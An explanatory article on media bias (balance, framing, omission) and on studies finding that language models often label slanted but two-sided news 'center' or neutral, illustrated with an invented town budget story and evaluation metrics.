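# Why language models read balanced news reporting as neutral and miss bias carried by framing and omission

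## What do balance, framing and omission mean in news reporting?

Media bias is slant in news coverage, deliberate or not, toward a party, a person or a point of view. Researchers have studied it since at least the 1950s but have not agreed on a definition, according to *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field. Some researchers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to detect bias. The model receives an article and returns a label such as "biased" or "neutral". The invented news item below is one that such a model might have to judge.

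> Council debates budget
>
> The town council debated its budget on Tuesday night. Administration spending rose 20 percent, from $10 million last year to $12 million. "Residents are paying more for desks and getting less on their streets," said Ruth Hale, who leads the opposition. "This budget keeps every library open and every road crew at work," said Tom Brandt, who leads the majority. The council votes on March 14.

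The reporter gives Hale and Brandt twelve words each, reports the spending figures correctly and uses flat wording, but omits that the council redefined the category this year. It moved payroll and computer staff, who cost $1.6 million, out of other departments' budgets and into administration. The staff and their salaries are the same as before. Without them, administration spending rose from $10 million to $10.4 million, or 4 percent, so four fifths of the reported increase comes from the accounting change.

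The complete version of the article has one more sentence, directly after the 20 percent figure: "Of the increase, $1.6 million pays for staff whom the council used to count under other departments." Three other versions each differ from the complete one in one way.

| Version | Change from the complete version | Who gets a quote | Can the reader tell that most of the rise is accounting? |
|---|---|---|---|
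| Complete | None | Hale and Brandt | Yes, at once |
| Stripped (the text above) | The explanation is missing | Hale and Brandt | No |
| Reordered | Same sentences, but Hale's attack supplies the headline and the explanation comes last | Hale and Brandt | Only by reading to the end |
| One-sided | Brandt's quote is missing | Hale | Yes, at once |

A matched pair is two versions of an article that differ only in the feature being tested, like the complete and stripped versions. The one-sided version is unfair to Brandt, and most editors would send it back, but its readers learn what happened to the money. The stripped version includes two quotes but omits that information.

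### Why reporters quote both sides

Balanced (both-sides) reporting presents the competing sides of a dispute, usually with similar space and in even language. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) starts from two older descriptions of the practice, neither of which requires reporters to find out who is right. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, wrote in 1989 that balance requires reporters to present legitimate spokespersons for the conflicting sides and to give both "roughly equal attention". The sociologist Herbert Gans wrote that journalists usually identify the dominant, most widespread or most vocal positions and then present "both sides".

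*The objectivity norm in American journalism* (Schudson, 2001) describes Republican newspapers of the 1890s that called their own party's rallies "monster meetings" and often ignored the Democrats' rallies. Democratic papers did the reverse. The usual explanation for the later shift to objectivity is that telegraph transmission was expensive and so favored bare facts, wire services had to please client papers of every party, and publishers wanted readers from both camps. Schudson doubts this because daily readership grew from 3.5 million in 1880 to 33 million in 1920, so many styles of journalism could make money, and he thinks strident partisanship very likely made the most. Even if cost and profit explain the habit, they do not explain why journalists came to treat it as a moral duty.

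He himself dates the change to the 1920s. Reporters had begun to see themselves as a profession, and they wanted some of the prestige of science and some distance from the press agents who were flooding newsrooms with planted stories. Editors needed rules to control a growing staff of junior reporters. When newspaper editors formed their first national association in 1922–23, they adopted a code that included the line "News reports should be free from opinion or bias of any kind."

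Reporters also use balance to protect themselves from accusations of bias, and this reason bears more directly on the budget story. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman, who observed reporters at a metropolitan daily, gives an example in *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish translation of her 1972 article. A senator claims that the United States trails the Soviet Union in some type of missile. The reporter cannot check this before the deadline, and perhaps never will, but can establish that the senator said it. So the reporter calls the defense secretary, who says the claim is false, and prints both statements. This protects the paper from the charge of favoring a party, but its readers still do not know whether the senator's claim is true.

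### When balance misleads

False balance means presenting two positions as more evenly supported by the evidence than they are. Suppose Hale had said that the town's bureaucracy grew by a fifth and Brandt had said that it barely grew. The council's accounts mostly support Brandt, so a reporter who printed only the two remarks would be presenting a checkable question as a difference of opinion. The accounts can't settle whether the town should spend less on administration, so giving each side equal space on that question is sensible.

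The best-known evidence that balance can mislead comes from climate coverage. Boykoff and Boykoff searched four leading American newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*) for stories on "global warming" from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 news stories, excluding editorials and letters, and sampled 636. They sorted the relevant stories by how each treated the claim that humans contribute to warming, and compared this coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

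Of the 340 stories in the sample that addressed that claim, 52.65 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35.29 percent presented both views but stressed the human contribution, which the two researchers judged closest to the science. Stories that stressed doubt about the human contribution made up 6.18 percent, and stories that presented only the human contribution made up 5.88 percent. Most coverage matched the scientists' view in 1988 and 1989, but from 1990 on the gap between them was statistically significant every year. In the balanced stories, reporters followed a rule meant to prevent bias and gave a small group of skeptics about half the attention.

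A second measure in the same study is weaker. Among 367 stories that dealt with what to do about warming, 78.20 percent were balanced between cautious or voluntary steps and urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. A blog post, Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), objects that this confuses what the science finds with what people ought to do about it, and notes that Max Boykoff made the same distinction himself in a later article. The objection is a good one, because a charge of false balance needs a question that evidence can answer, but it doesn't affect the 52.65 percent figure.

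The 2004 figures also do not describe the press of later years. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that addressed the causes of climate change, 90 percent represented the science accurately, and 150, or just under 6 percent, were falsely balanced. The later sample includes editorials and letters and covers many more papers, so the two studies do not give a reliable trend, but they do show that journalists can largely give up false balance.

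### Framing and omission

The slant in the stripped and reordered versions of the budget story comes from what they leave out or put first. Unlike the quotes in the climate stories, their two quotes do not contradict each other on any fact.

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", so that one reading of the event comes more easily than others. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable, and a writer can make a fact salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. A writer can use a frame for up to four purposes: defining a problem, naming its cause, passing a moral judgment and suggesting a remedy. In the reordered version, Hale's attack serves most of these purposes before the reader has seen any figures. It defines the problem as the cost of desks and presents residents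 as the ones losing out. The accounting sentence is still there at the bottom, but by then the story seems like a scandal and the sentence like a minor detail.

Emphasis alone can change people's choices. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that 200 people would be saved under the safer program, 72 percent chose it. When told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did. News readers may respond differently from people in an experiment, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs to it.

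Reporters can carefully balance a story while staying within a single frame. According to Entman, American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies for Iraq's aggression against Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Supporters of each remedy cited competing facts. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly came up, because the political elite had tacitly agreed not to argue for it. Counting the quotes from each side would not have revealed this omission. Entman therefore distinguishes between scattering a few opposing facts through a story and challenging its dominant frame, and he thinks journalists often do the first while believing they have done the second.

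The reporters Tuchman observed knew they were open to criticism for how they began a story. They could attribute an opinion to whoever voiced it, but they had to answer for the first sentence themselves. One reporter opened his story on an anti-draft rally with the size of the crowd and the number of draft cards on display. He complained that a rival paper was biased because it had opened with a violent incident, when all but two or three of the thousands present had behaved peacefully. Tuchman notes that the rival could have replied that the violence was the most important fact of the day.

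Omission means leaving out a fact that a reader would need to judge the article's main claim fairly. Leaving out the $1.6 million is an omission in this sense. Every reporter also leaves out details that readers don't need for that judgment, such as the color of the council chamber. A reader could not work out the $1.6 million figure from the stripped version. It is part of the outside context, meaning facts that are not in the article and must come from other coverage, records or background knowledge. In this case, the figure comes from the council's accounts.

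### Lexical and informational bias

Researchers who build bias detectors often distinguish lexical bias from informational bias. Lexical bias is slant that comes from word choice. If the reporter had written that administration spending "ballooned", an editor could remove the slant by changing the verb to "rose", without losing the fact. Informational bias is slant that comes from which facts a writer includes or leaves out, and where the writer places them, whatever the wording. Suppose the reporter added, truthfully, that Brandt's sister works in the payroll office. An editor who thought that unfair would have to cut the sentence, because rewording it would not remove the slant.

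Fan, White and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction in *In Plain Sight* and built a dataset named BASIL to study it. They chose 100 news events from 2010 to 2019 and took one article about each event from each of three outlets, Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Annotators who did not know the outlet marked every passage that tended to sway a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story. They often disagreed at first about which passages to mark, and settled the final labels by discussion. To decide whether a detail was background or bias, they checked the other two articles on the event. If another outlet had included the detail too, it was probably background.

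The 300 articles contained 1,727 marked passages, of which 1,249 (72.3 percent) were informational and 478 lexical. Lexical bias clustered in the first quarter of an article, while informational bias could appear anywhere. In a typical example, from a Fox News report on Donald Trump's declaration of a national emergency at the border, the writer added that Trump had criticized Barack Obama for using executive action. The addition makes Trump look like a hypocrite without using any loaded words.

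Almost half of the informational bias, 48.7 percent, was in quotations. Tuchman gives an example of how this can happen. After a group met a federal attorney about the killing of Black students in Orangeburg, South Carolina, a reporter pressed a minister in the group for a short verdict until the minister offered the word "cruelty". The reporter later explained that he wanted the quote so he would not have to call the attorney cruel himself. Reporters can include an opinion without stating it in their own voice by choosing which quotes to use.

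BASIL has a gap that matters for the budget story. Annotators could mark only words that were on the page, so a missing fact leaves nothing to mark, and the 72.3 percent gives no idea how common omission is. (The term itself can also confuse: Boykoff and Boykoff use "informational bias" for the distortion that newsroom norms and routines produce, false balance included.)

### How researchers score a model

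In the simplest setup, a researcher gives a model only the text of an article and asks it to label the article (as biased or neutral, or as left, center or right), score it on a scale, or identify the passages that carry the slant. The researcher then compares the model's answers with labels from human annotators. Center-collapse means answering "center" too often when the choices are left, center and right.

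Suppose the annotators labeled 40 of 100 articles biased. The model flags 20 articles, and 16 of those are among the 40.

- Precision is the share of flagged articles that the annotators labeled biased: 16/20, or 80 percent.
- Recall is the share of the articles labeled biased that the model flags: 16/40, or 40 percent.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here that is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.53, closer to the lower figure than a plain average would be.

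This model is usually right when it flags an article as biased, but it misses 24 of the 40 biased articles. Its precision alone would make it look good, because precision doesn't count the biased articles it misses.

Agreement measures how often two judges give the same answer. In the example, the model and the annotators agree on 16 biased articles and 56 neutral ones, so raw agreement is 72 percent. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If the annotators call 40 percent of articles biased and the model calls 20 percent biased, guessing independently at those rates would make them agree on 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 56 percent of articles. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is (0.72 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.36.

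Researchers use the same measure to compare one annotator with another, and correcting for chance agreement can lower the score sharply. Two of the annotators working for Fan and colleagues agreed 93.7 percent of the time on whether a passage aimed at its target directly or through someone else, yet their kappa was only 0.12. The great majority of passages were direct, so two people answering "direct" out of habit would have agreed nearly as often. McAllister and colleagues report lower raw agreement, at 89.6 percent, but their result is stronger after correcting for chance, with a score of 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works for more than two coders.

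Language models tend to flag loaded wording but rate articles as neutral when they quote both parties in measured language, even if emphasis, framing or a missing fact makes those articles biased. Given the budget story, a model with this tendency flags the one-sided version and labels the stripped version neutral.

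## How often do language models call slanted news neutral?

Several studies have found that "center" and "unbiased" are more common among language models' labels for news than among the reference labels. It is much less clear how often models call a slanted article neutral because the article quotes both sides. Measuring that would require a set of articles that quote both sides but that people still judge slanted, and the large test sets don't mark which of their articles quote both sides.

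### Nine models and 12,000 articles

The clearest evidence that models lean toward the center comes from *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers drew 12,000 articles from an existing collection of about 35,000 news articles with left, center or right labels from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news. A third of the 12,000 had each label. They gave nine models the headline and text of each article, along with the same few solved examples every time, and required them to answer with one of the three labels.

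Random guessing would match a third of the labels, for an accuracy of 0.333. So would answering "center" every time.

| Model | Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Commercial | 0.480 |
| GPT-5 | Commercial | 0.475 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Commercial | 0.470 |
| Grok 4 | Commercial | 0.429 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 0.408 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Open-weight | 0.396 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Commercial | 0.373 |
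| Phi 4 mini | Open-weight | 0.354 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Open-weight | 0.335 |

(Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. DeepSeek V3.2 is also available that way, but Kennedy and colleagues group it with the commercial models.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the nine models, matched the AllSides label on about 5,760 articles, compared with 4,000 expected from guessing. Its kappa was 0.221. Ministral 3 did no better than chance.

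Accuracy does not show the direction of a model's errors, so Kennedy and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the labels in each category. All five commercial models showed marked center-collapse. Ministral 3, Phi 4 and Qwen 3 showed it to a lesser extent, and Llama 3.1 did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored best and also used "left" and "right" more than the other commercial models.

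The macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for each of the three labels, support the same conclusion. A model that always answered "center" would have an accuracy of 0.333 but a macro-F1 of 0.167, because its F1 would be 0.5 on center articles and zero on the other two groups. When macro-F1 is well below accuracy, the model is probably overusing one label. DeepSeek V3.2 had a macro-F1 of 0.289 and an accuracy of 0.373. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores were close, at 0.462 and 0.480.

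Apart from DeepSeek, the commercial models largely agreed with one another, although none agreed much with AllSides. Random mistakes would not produce that pattern, so the models seem to share a stricter standard for what counts as slanted than the one behind the AllSides labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, since they mostly follow the outlet's rating.

These results show a general lean toward the center. An article labeled "left" might openly attack a Republican senator or calmly report the news with one important fact missing, and the study does not separate the two. It therefore can't show whether quoting both parties makes a model more likely to answer "center".

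The instructions can also make "center" the correct answer for a two-sided article. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) tested older GPT models on AllSides news with several prompts. One defined center news as news that is neutral or "balances perspectives from both left and right viewpoints". A model following this definition could reasonably label the stripped budget story "center", because the story does balance two perspectives. In another prompt, the researchers asked the model to reconsider its first answer and told it that bias lies in the writing, not in the choice of events to cover, though they also listed highly selected facts as a warning sign. With prompts like these, a "center" label on a slanted but balanced article may be due to the definition as much as to the model.

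### Summaries that drift to the center

In the second stage, Kennedy and colleagues had the same nine models summarize 1,000 other articles, again split evenly by label. Each model summarized every article four times, in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) each time. One prompt asked for a faithful summary, and the other three asked for a centrist, a left-leaning and a right-leaning one. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled each summary left, center or right without seeing the original article.

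Gemini labeled between 89 and 97 percent of the centrist summaries "center", depending on the model that wrote them. Its recognition of slanted summaries varied far more. Among summaries written by the commercial models, it recognized 95.3 percent of Grok 4's left-leaning ones as left, but only 51.9 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's. For every model, it recognized a smaller share of the right-leaning summaries: 83.4 percent for Grok 4, 61.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32.4 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, and between 7 and 17 percent for the open-weight models. When Gemini did not recognize a summary's intended slant, it usually labeled the summary "center" and rarely the opposite side.

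Kennedy and colleagues treat this as center-collapse in writing as well as in labeling. But the judge is one of the models that overused "center" in the first stage, so it may have missed a slant in some of the summaries it labeled "center." Without human ratings, there is no way to tell these from summaries that were actually neutral. The differences between the writing models are more reliable, because the same judge labeled all the summaries.

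Gemini's labels for the commercial models' faithful summaries matched the original article's AllSides label only 41 to 44 percent of the time, but its labels for full articles in the first stage matched only 47 percent of the time. Even a summary that kept all of an article's slant would probably not have scored much higher, so the low match rates don't show that the summaries lost most of the slant.

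Summaries can also drift away from the center. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave open-weight models sets of articles with equal shares from the left, center and right, and measured the leaning of the summaries that combined them. Center perspectives made up only 4.1 to 22.3 percent of the output, and for most models right-leaning content made up 37.5 to 65.6 percent. These models had no instruction to lean either way, whereas Kennedy and colleagues asked for a slant and checked whether it appeared. A lean toward the center in one task is therefore a poor guide to how a model will lean in another.

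### How much the lean varies

Two models can label the same articles "center" at very different rates. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 22,000 BBC and *Guardian* articles from 2020 to 2024 on Russia and Ukraine or on Israel and the Palestinians. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, label each article left, center or right, and deliberately did not define those words in the prompt. They then divided each outlet's coverage by conflict and by whether it appeared before or during the war.

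| Outlet | "Center" according to Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Center" according to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 81–89% | 35–64% |
| *Guardian* | 60–87% | 20–43% |

For each outlet, Gemini's lowest share is higher than DeepSeek's highest. DeepSeek labeled most of the *Guardian*'s wartime coverage of Israel and Gaza "left", while an older classifier built on the language model BERT labeled more of it "right" than "left".

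Chandra and colleagues had no human labels, so these figures do not show that Gemini missed anything. Much of the BBC's war reporting may well be neutral. But the figures show that a reader who used Gemini 1.5 Flash to check the *Guardian* would get very different results from one who used DeepSeek-V3. They also make it hard to treat center-collapse as a fixed trait of a model family, since the later DeepSeek V3.2 leaned heavily toward the center in the test by Kennedy and colleagues. The articles, prompts and model versions all differed, any of which could explain the change.

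Models also lean toward neutral labels on texts that make no attempt at balance. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open-weight models on tweets about abortion. Human labelers had marked 67.5 percent of the tweets as against abortion, 16.4 percent as in favor and 16.1 percent as neither. Mistral and Qwen each labeled only 43.9 percent "against", and Zephyr only 27.9 percent. Many of the tweets they missed were labeled "none". The pattern held under all four prompts in the study. Tweets rarely quote two spokespersons, so balanced quotation can't have produced these errors. Some models give a neutral label even when the writer has plainly taken a side, and any test of balanced news has to separate that tendency from the effect of balance.

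### Human and model labels on the Israel–Hamas war

*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, November 2025) is the study that most closely addresses the question of balance. It covers about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts on the Israel–Gaza conflict from October 7, 2023 to January 31, 2024. The texts were in English, Arabic, French, Hebrew and Hindi, and the team worked from English translations.

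Three researchers separately gave each text one of seven labels: unbiased, unclear, biased against Palestine, biased against Israel, biased against both, biased against others, or not applicable. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.65 to 0.68, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Their guidelines define unbiased text as objective reporting that represents all sides fairly and avoids loaded language. In one example of unbiased text, international mediators say that both parties are willing to negotiate. Text counts as biased against Palestine if, among other things, it unfairly omits or plays down Palestinian viewpoints.

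The team compared several models' answers with the human labels on 2,961 of the texts. GPT-5, with no definitions or examples in its prompt, matched 55.3 percent of the labels, for a kappa of 0.338. RoBERTa-MNLI, a much older and smaller language model, matched 41.9 percent with the definitions, for a kappa of 0.133. A program that always answered "unbiased" would have scored nearly as well as RoBERTa-MNLI, because the annotators gave that label to 41 percent of the texts.

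RoBERTa-MNLI labeled 57 percent of the texts "unbiased". It missed the bias in more than half of the texts that people had labeled biased against Palestine and in 42 percent of those labeled biased against Israel, often calling them "unbiased". Although it overused the neutral label, it also found bias in a third of the texts that people considered neutral.

GPT-5 did best on the two most common labels, with an F1 of 0.62 on both "unbiased" and "biased against Palestine". It tended to choose "unbiased" for nuanced texts and for texts with rarer labels. Some of its disagreement with the annotators was probably because it had not seen the annotation guidelines when it produced these scores. Under those guidelines, a headline about President Biden's response to a "Hamas Terrorist Attack on Israel" counts as biased against Palestine because it uses "terrorist" without mentioning Palestinian grievances,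 though many readers would not call it biased.

Banik and colleagues conclude that people and models agree less when bias is implicit or depends on context. They report that models often labeled ambiguous or balanced texts "unbiased", where people inferred a stance from emphasis, omission and how the text related the parties to one another. This is the failure in the budget story, but the evidence for it comes from reading the errors. Banik and colleagues do not report the number of balanced texts or a separate score for implicit bias.

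The study also found the opposite error, labeling neutral text as biased. The team trained a version of RoBERTa on the human labels, which raised its accuracy to 77.2 percent. This version often labeled statements that gave both sides' positions as biased against one side. It also mistook quotation for opinion, and labeled as biased a headline that only attributed a statement to Benjamin Netanyahu.

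The study's texts limit what it can show about balance. A headline or short post has little room for two quotes, let alone a misleading order of facts. The study's definition of "unbiased" also favors texts that represent all sides fairly, so annotators who followed it closely might themselves have labeled some balanced but slanted texts unbiased.

### Where models match human judges

Some results seem to directly contradict the claim that models miss slant. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o identified the slant of economic articles with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for the majority vote of human annotators on the same articles. Agreement (kappa) between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.90.

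The researchers had eight language models write all of the articles from real economic headlines. They asked for each article to be written as a socialist journalist, as a capitalist journalist, or with no perspective specified. An answer was correct if it named the perspective requested in the prompt. For the headline "How to Focus in a Manic Market", the socialist article blamed the turbulence on a system that rewards speculation at ordinary people's expense, while the capitalist article presented it as an opportunity for investors. The researchers masked words such as "capitalism" for the human annotators, so people had to rely on values and tone. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4o can recognize framing, at least when a single frame runs through the whole text.

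The task was also easier than judging a newspaper article in other ways. Human annotators saw the three versions side by side and had to use each label exactly once, so labeling two determined the third. Each model labeled articles it had written. GPT-4o may have written especially clear examples, since human annotators also agreed with one another more on its articles than on any other model's. The other seven models labeled their own articles with 48 to 89 percent accuracy, and their agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.14 to 0.53.

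The same researchers then asked each model which of several articles on a topic was the least biased. GPT-4o picked the neutral article 98 percent of the time when it was one of three choices. When it had to choose between the socialist and capitalist articles, it picked the capitalist one as less biased 94 percent of the time. Both articles were slanted by design, so a judge with no preference would have chosen more evenly between them. The headlines came from a collection of financial news, and an article that favors markets may sound more like ordinary business reporting. In that case, GPT-4o was treating the familiar frame as neutral, and it could do the same with real news. On political topics, its choices were close to even, at 53 percent for the Democratic article and 47 percent for the Republican.

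Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) report the other strong result in *Neutralizing the Narrative*. They collected more than 30,000 articles about crime from five American outlets and had six models score paragraphs from 0 (little or no bias) to 2 (extreme bias). Five people then rated each test paragraph. GPT-4o mini gave the same score as the human majority on 92.5 percent of paragraphs, with a kappa of 0.72.

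Those people saw the model's score and its reasons, assessed whether the score was valid, and gave their own score in the same task, so their judgments were not independent. People who see a plausible answer first tend to stay near it, so the agreement is probably higher than if they had rated the paragraphs blind. Most paragraphs also had no bias to find, and the two published figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 73 percent of paragraphs: (0.925 − 0.721) / (1 − 0.721) ≈ 0.73. A kappa of 0.72 is still good agreement, and much better than any model achieved on the AllSides labels.

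The kind of bias tested was also much narrower. The article describes the prompt as covering loaded language, selective framing and omission, but the prompt in its appendix covers only bias against racial and religious groups. It instructs the model to ignore every other kind and report no bias, so a model following it should answer 0, for no bias, on the budget story. Scoring single paragraphs also hides the order of facts across a news article and whether a fact missing from one paragraph appears in the next.

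GPT-4o mini did less well in a later part of the study, where it rated its own rewrites as free of bias much more often than people did. It rewrote the paragraphs it had flagged, with instructions to remove the bias and keep the facts, and then the model and a panel of people rated the results. Under the most thorough of three prompts, people found no remaining bias in 56.4 percent of the moderately biased paragraphs and 44.8 percent of the extremely biased ones, while the model rated 90.0 and 86.4 percent as free of bias.

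After the model cleaned up the wording, it and people largely stopped agreeing. One would expect this if GPT-4o mini relied on loaded language while people also responded to the facts that remained, but Kuo and colleagues did not test that explanation. A simpler one is that a model that rewrites a paragraph until it meets its own standard will usually rate the result as neutral.

### Models released in 2026

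Newer models do not call everything neutral. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, October 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4 on 50 English news articles. The models had to find nine kinds of passage that exploit a reader's mental shortcuts, such as a claim that the article keeps repeating or an expert's title used in place of evidence. This is a more specific task than labelling an article left or right. Two trained annotators had marked the same articles, and a third person had settled the final labels.

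When identifying which kinds of bias an article contained, the models reached an F1 between 0.45 and 0.62 without examples, and between 0.64 and 0.69 with ten solved examples in the prompt. The two annotators scored 0.745 against each other. The models were much worse at identifying the biased passages. The best model reached 0.22 on this task, compared with 0.50 for the annotators.

The models over-reported several kinds of bias. On average, they found too much weight on negative information in 39 of the 50 articles, compared with 23 in the final labels, and misuse of authority in 30, compared with 19. Four articles contained none of the nine kinds, but in one of them all six models marked a sentence that cited a public health agency for a fact and another that plainly reported a death toll.

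The wording of the question may explain much of the contrast with center-collapse. A model that has to choose between left, center and right can always answer "center". A list of nine faults instead prompts it to look for each one. Fettach and De Bie also gave the models one-line definitions, while the annotators had a full codebook, so some of the false alarms may come from the brief instructions.

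The errors still suggest that the models relied on conspicuous words. The models marked some passages for misuse of authority where the annotators had marked nothing. Of these passages, 59 percent contained a term such as "expert" or "according to", compared with 26 percent of random stretches of the same articles. For negativity, the figures were 59 percent and 20 percent.

*BAIT* does not report results for two-sided articles separately, and, as with the BASIL dataset, annotators have no text to mark when a fact is missing. But two of the nine kinds depend on an omission. Citing an expert is a fault only if the credential replaces evidence, and praising the past is a fault only if the writer leaves out the past's problems. Both were among the three kinds the models located worst, with average scores of 0.10 and 0.06. The models often picked out the expert or the reference to the past, but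 they were poor at telling whether the article had left out the evidence or the past's problems.

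## Are the models wrong, or do people disagree about what bias is?

A model that labels the stripped budget story "center" is wrong only if neutral reporting requires more than quoting Hale and Brandt evenly. People who study and rate the news disagree about whether it does, and researchers have scored models against labels based on different answers.

### Two views of neutrality

On the even-treatment view, a report is neutral if it treats the competing parties alike. The stripped story passes because it has equal quotes and flat wording. The main argument for this view is that anyone can check for even treatment by reading the report. Judging the selection of facts requires deciding which missing facts matter, and people may decide that according to their politics. Hale's supporters could complain that the story leaves out the potholes, and Brandt's that it leaves out the number of library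 visits. Every article leaves something out, so a judge who counts every omission can call any article biased.

On the fair-selection view, a report must also give readers the facts they need to understand it. The stripped story fails because its readers mistake an accounting change for new spending. That mistake helps Hale, and Brandt's quote does not correct it. Supporters of this view can answer the complaint about potholes by counting only facts that bear on the article's main claim. Unlike the potholes, the $1.6 million changes what the 20 percent figure means, and Hale and Brandt could both confirm it in the council's accounts.

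The budget story is easier than many real disputes, in which the parties also disagree about what the main claim is. Whether the models are wrong depends on whether readers with different politics can agree on which missing facts matter. If they can, a model that calls the stripped story neutral is failing at something people can do. Otherwise, some of the omissions that models "miss" matter only in one annotator's opinion.

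Republicans and Democrats can judge the same coverage differently. *EVINCE* (2024) describes a 2016 study by Budak, Goel and Rao in which Republican annotators often saw news about Republican scandals as negatively biased, while Democrats saw it as neutral. That doesn't show which group was right, but a researcher who hired only Democrats would have ended up with different reference labels.

Published definitions include both views. The *Methodology* of Media Bias Detector, a University of Pennsylvania project, defines bias as "preferential selection of stories, facts, people, events, or viewpoints", which is close to the fair-selection view. The prompts of Wang and colleagues count a balance of left and right perspectives as "center", which is close to the even-treatment view. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used a different prompt,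 which tells the model to disregard the ideology of people the writer merely quotes and to judge the article's overall framing and presentation. A model following this prompt can't call the budget story neutral just because it quotes both parties. But almost half of the informational bias in the BASIL articles was in quotations, so a model that takes the instruction too literally could ignore a slanted choice of quotes.

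### What counts as "unbiased" in FIGNEWS

Annotators learn what counts as bias from examples as well as definitions. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams labeled Facebook posts about the war in Gaza. The organizers illustrated the label "Unbiased" with a short invented report in which the Israeli military acts "in response to rocket attacks from Gaza", each side reports casualties, and foreign leaders urge restraint.

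The report uses even wording and includes both sides, but it omits how many people died on each side and starts with the rockets, so that Israel appears only to be responding. Someone who holds the fair-selection view could object to either choice. This example would teach annotators not to mark either one as bias, and a model that labels such a text "unbiased" gives the answer the organizers wanted.

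Each team in FIGNEWS wrote its own guidelines, so comparing agreement within and between teams helps measure how much the guidelines matter. Sixteen teams with 85 annotators labeled posts for bias, choosing among seven labels. The average kappa was 0.445 between members of the same team and 0.219 between members of different teams. The largest team, NLPColab, had 21 annotators who reached 0.788 with one another but only 0.277 with the other teams. For Sina, the figures were 0.614 and 0.118. The organizers measured the two kinds of agreement on different posts, and teammates may have had more in common than their guidelines. Even so, high agreement inside a team is poor evidence that outsiders would accept its labels.

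The teams agreed about some posts. When a post plainly reported that pro-Palestinian protesters had marched in New York to call for a ceasefire, 94 percent of them labeled it "unbiased." They split over a post saying that Hamas had invited Elon Musk to see the "devastation heaped upon the Gaza Strip by Israel": 63 percent called it biased against Israel and 31 percent called it unbiased. Some annotators may have read "heaped" as the writer's own loaded verb and others as a paraphrase of Hamas, in which case the dispute was not about missing facts.

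The FIGNEWS posts match the collection that Banik and colleagues used in number, dates, languages and labels. GPT-5's kappa of 0.338 with their labels was about half the agreement among their three researchers. Yet no FIGNEWS team averaged more than 0.291 with the other teams, and GPT-5 worked without the researchers' definitions, as an outside team would. The comparison is rough because the three researchers settled their disagreements by discussion, which removed some random error from their labels. It still suggests that much of the gap between GPT-5 and the researchers is the usual disagreement between groups that have never agreed on rules.

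### How AllSides labels reach an article

The center-collapse that Kennedy and colleagues measured depends on labels from AllSides. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected the 34,737 articles from 73 outlets for *We Can Detect Your Bias*. They write that AllSides judges articles individually, through blind surveys, editorial reviews, outside analysis and community feedback. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, likewise writes that in-house experts label both outlets and articles over several rounds of review.

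On its own pages, AllSides says it rates "each media outlet or writer", and it presents every method on Baly's list as a way to rate a source. AllSides' *News Curation Principles*, which Chatterjee cites, include the sentence "We rate the perspective of sources, not their credibility or accuracy" and nothing about rating single articles. AllSides explained in 2023 that its daily roundups show three headlines side by side from sources it has already rated left, center and right.

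So an article most likely gets its label from its outlet. AllSides may have worked differently in 2020, but Baly and colleagues counted only 1,080 articles (3.11 percent) whose label differs from their outlet's, which is consistent with this. Those articles could come from columnists with their own ratings, outlets whose news and opinion pages AllSides rates separately, or outlets whose rating changed.

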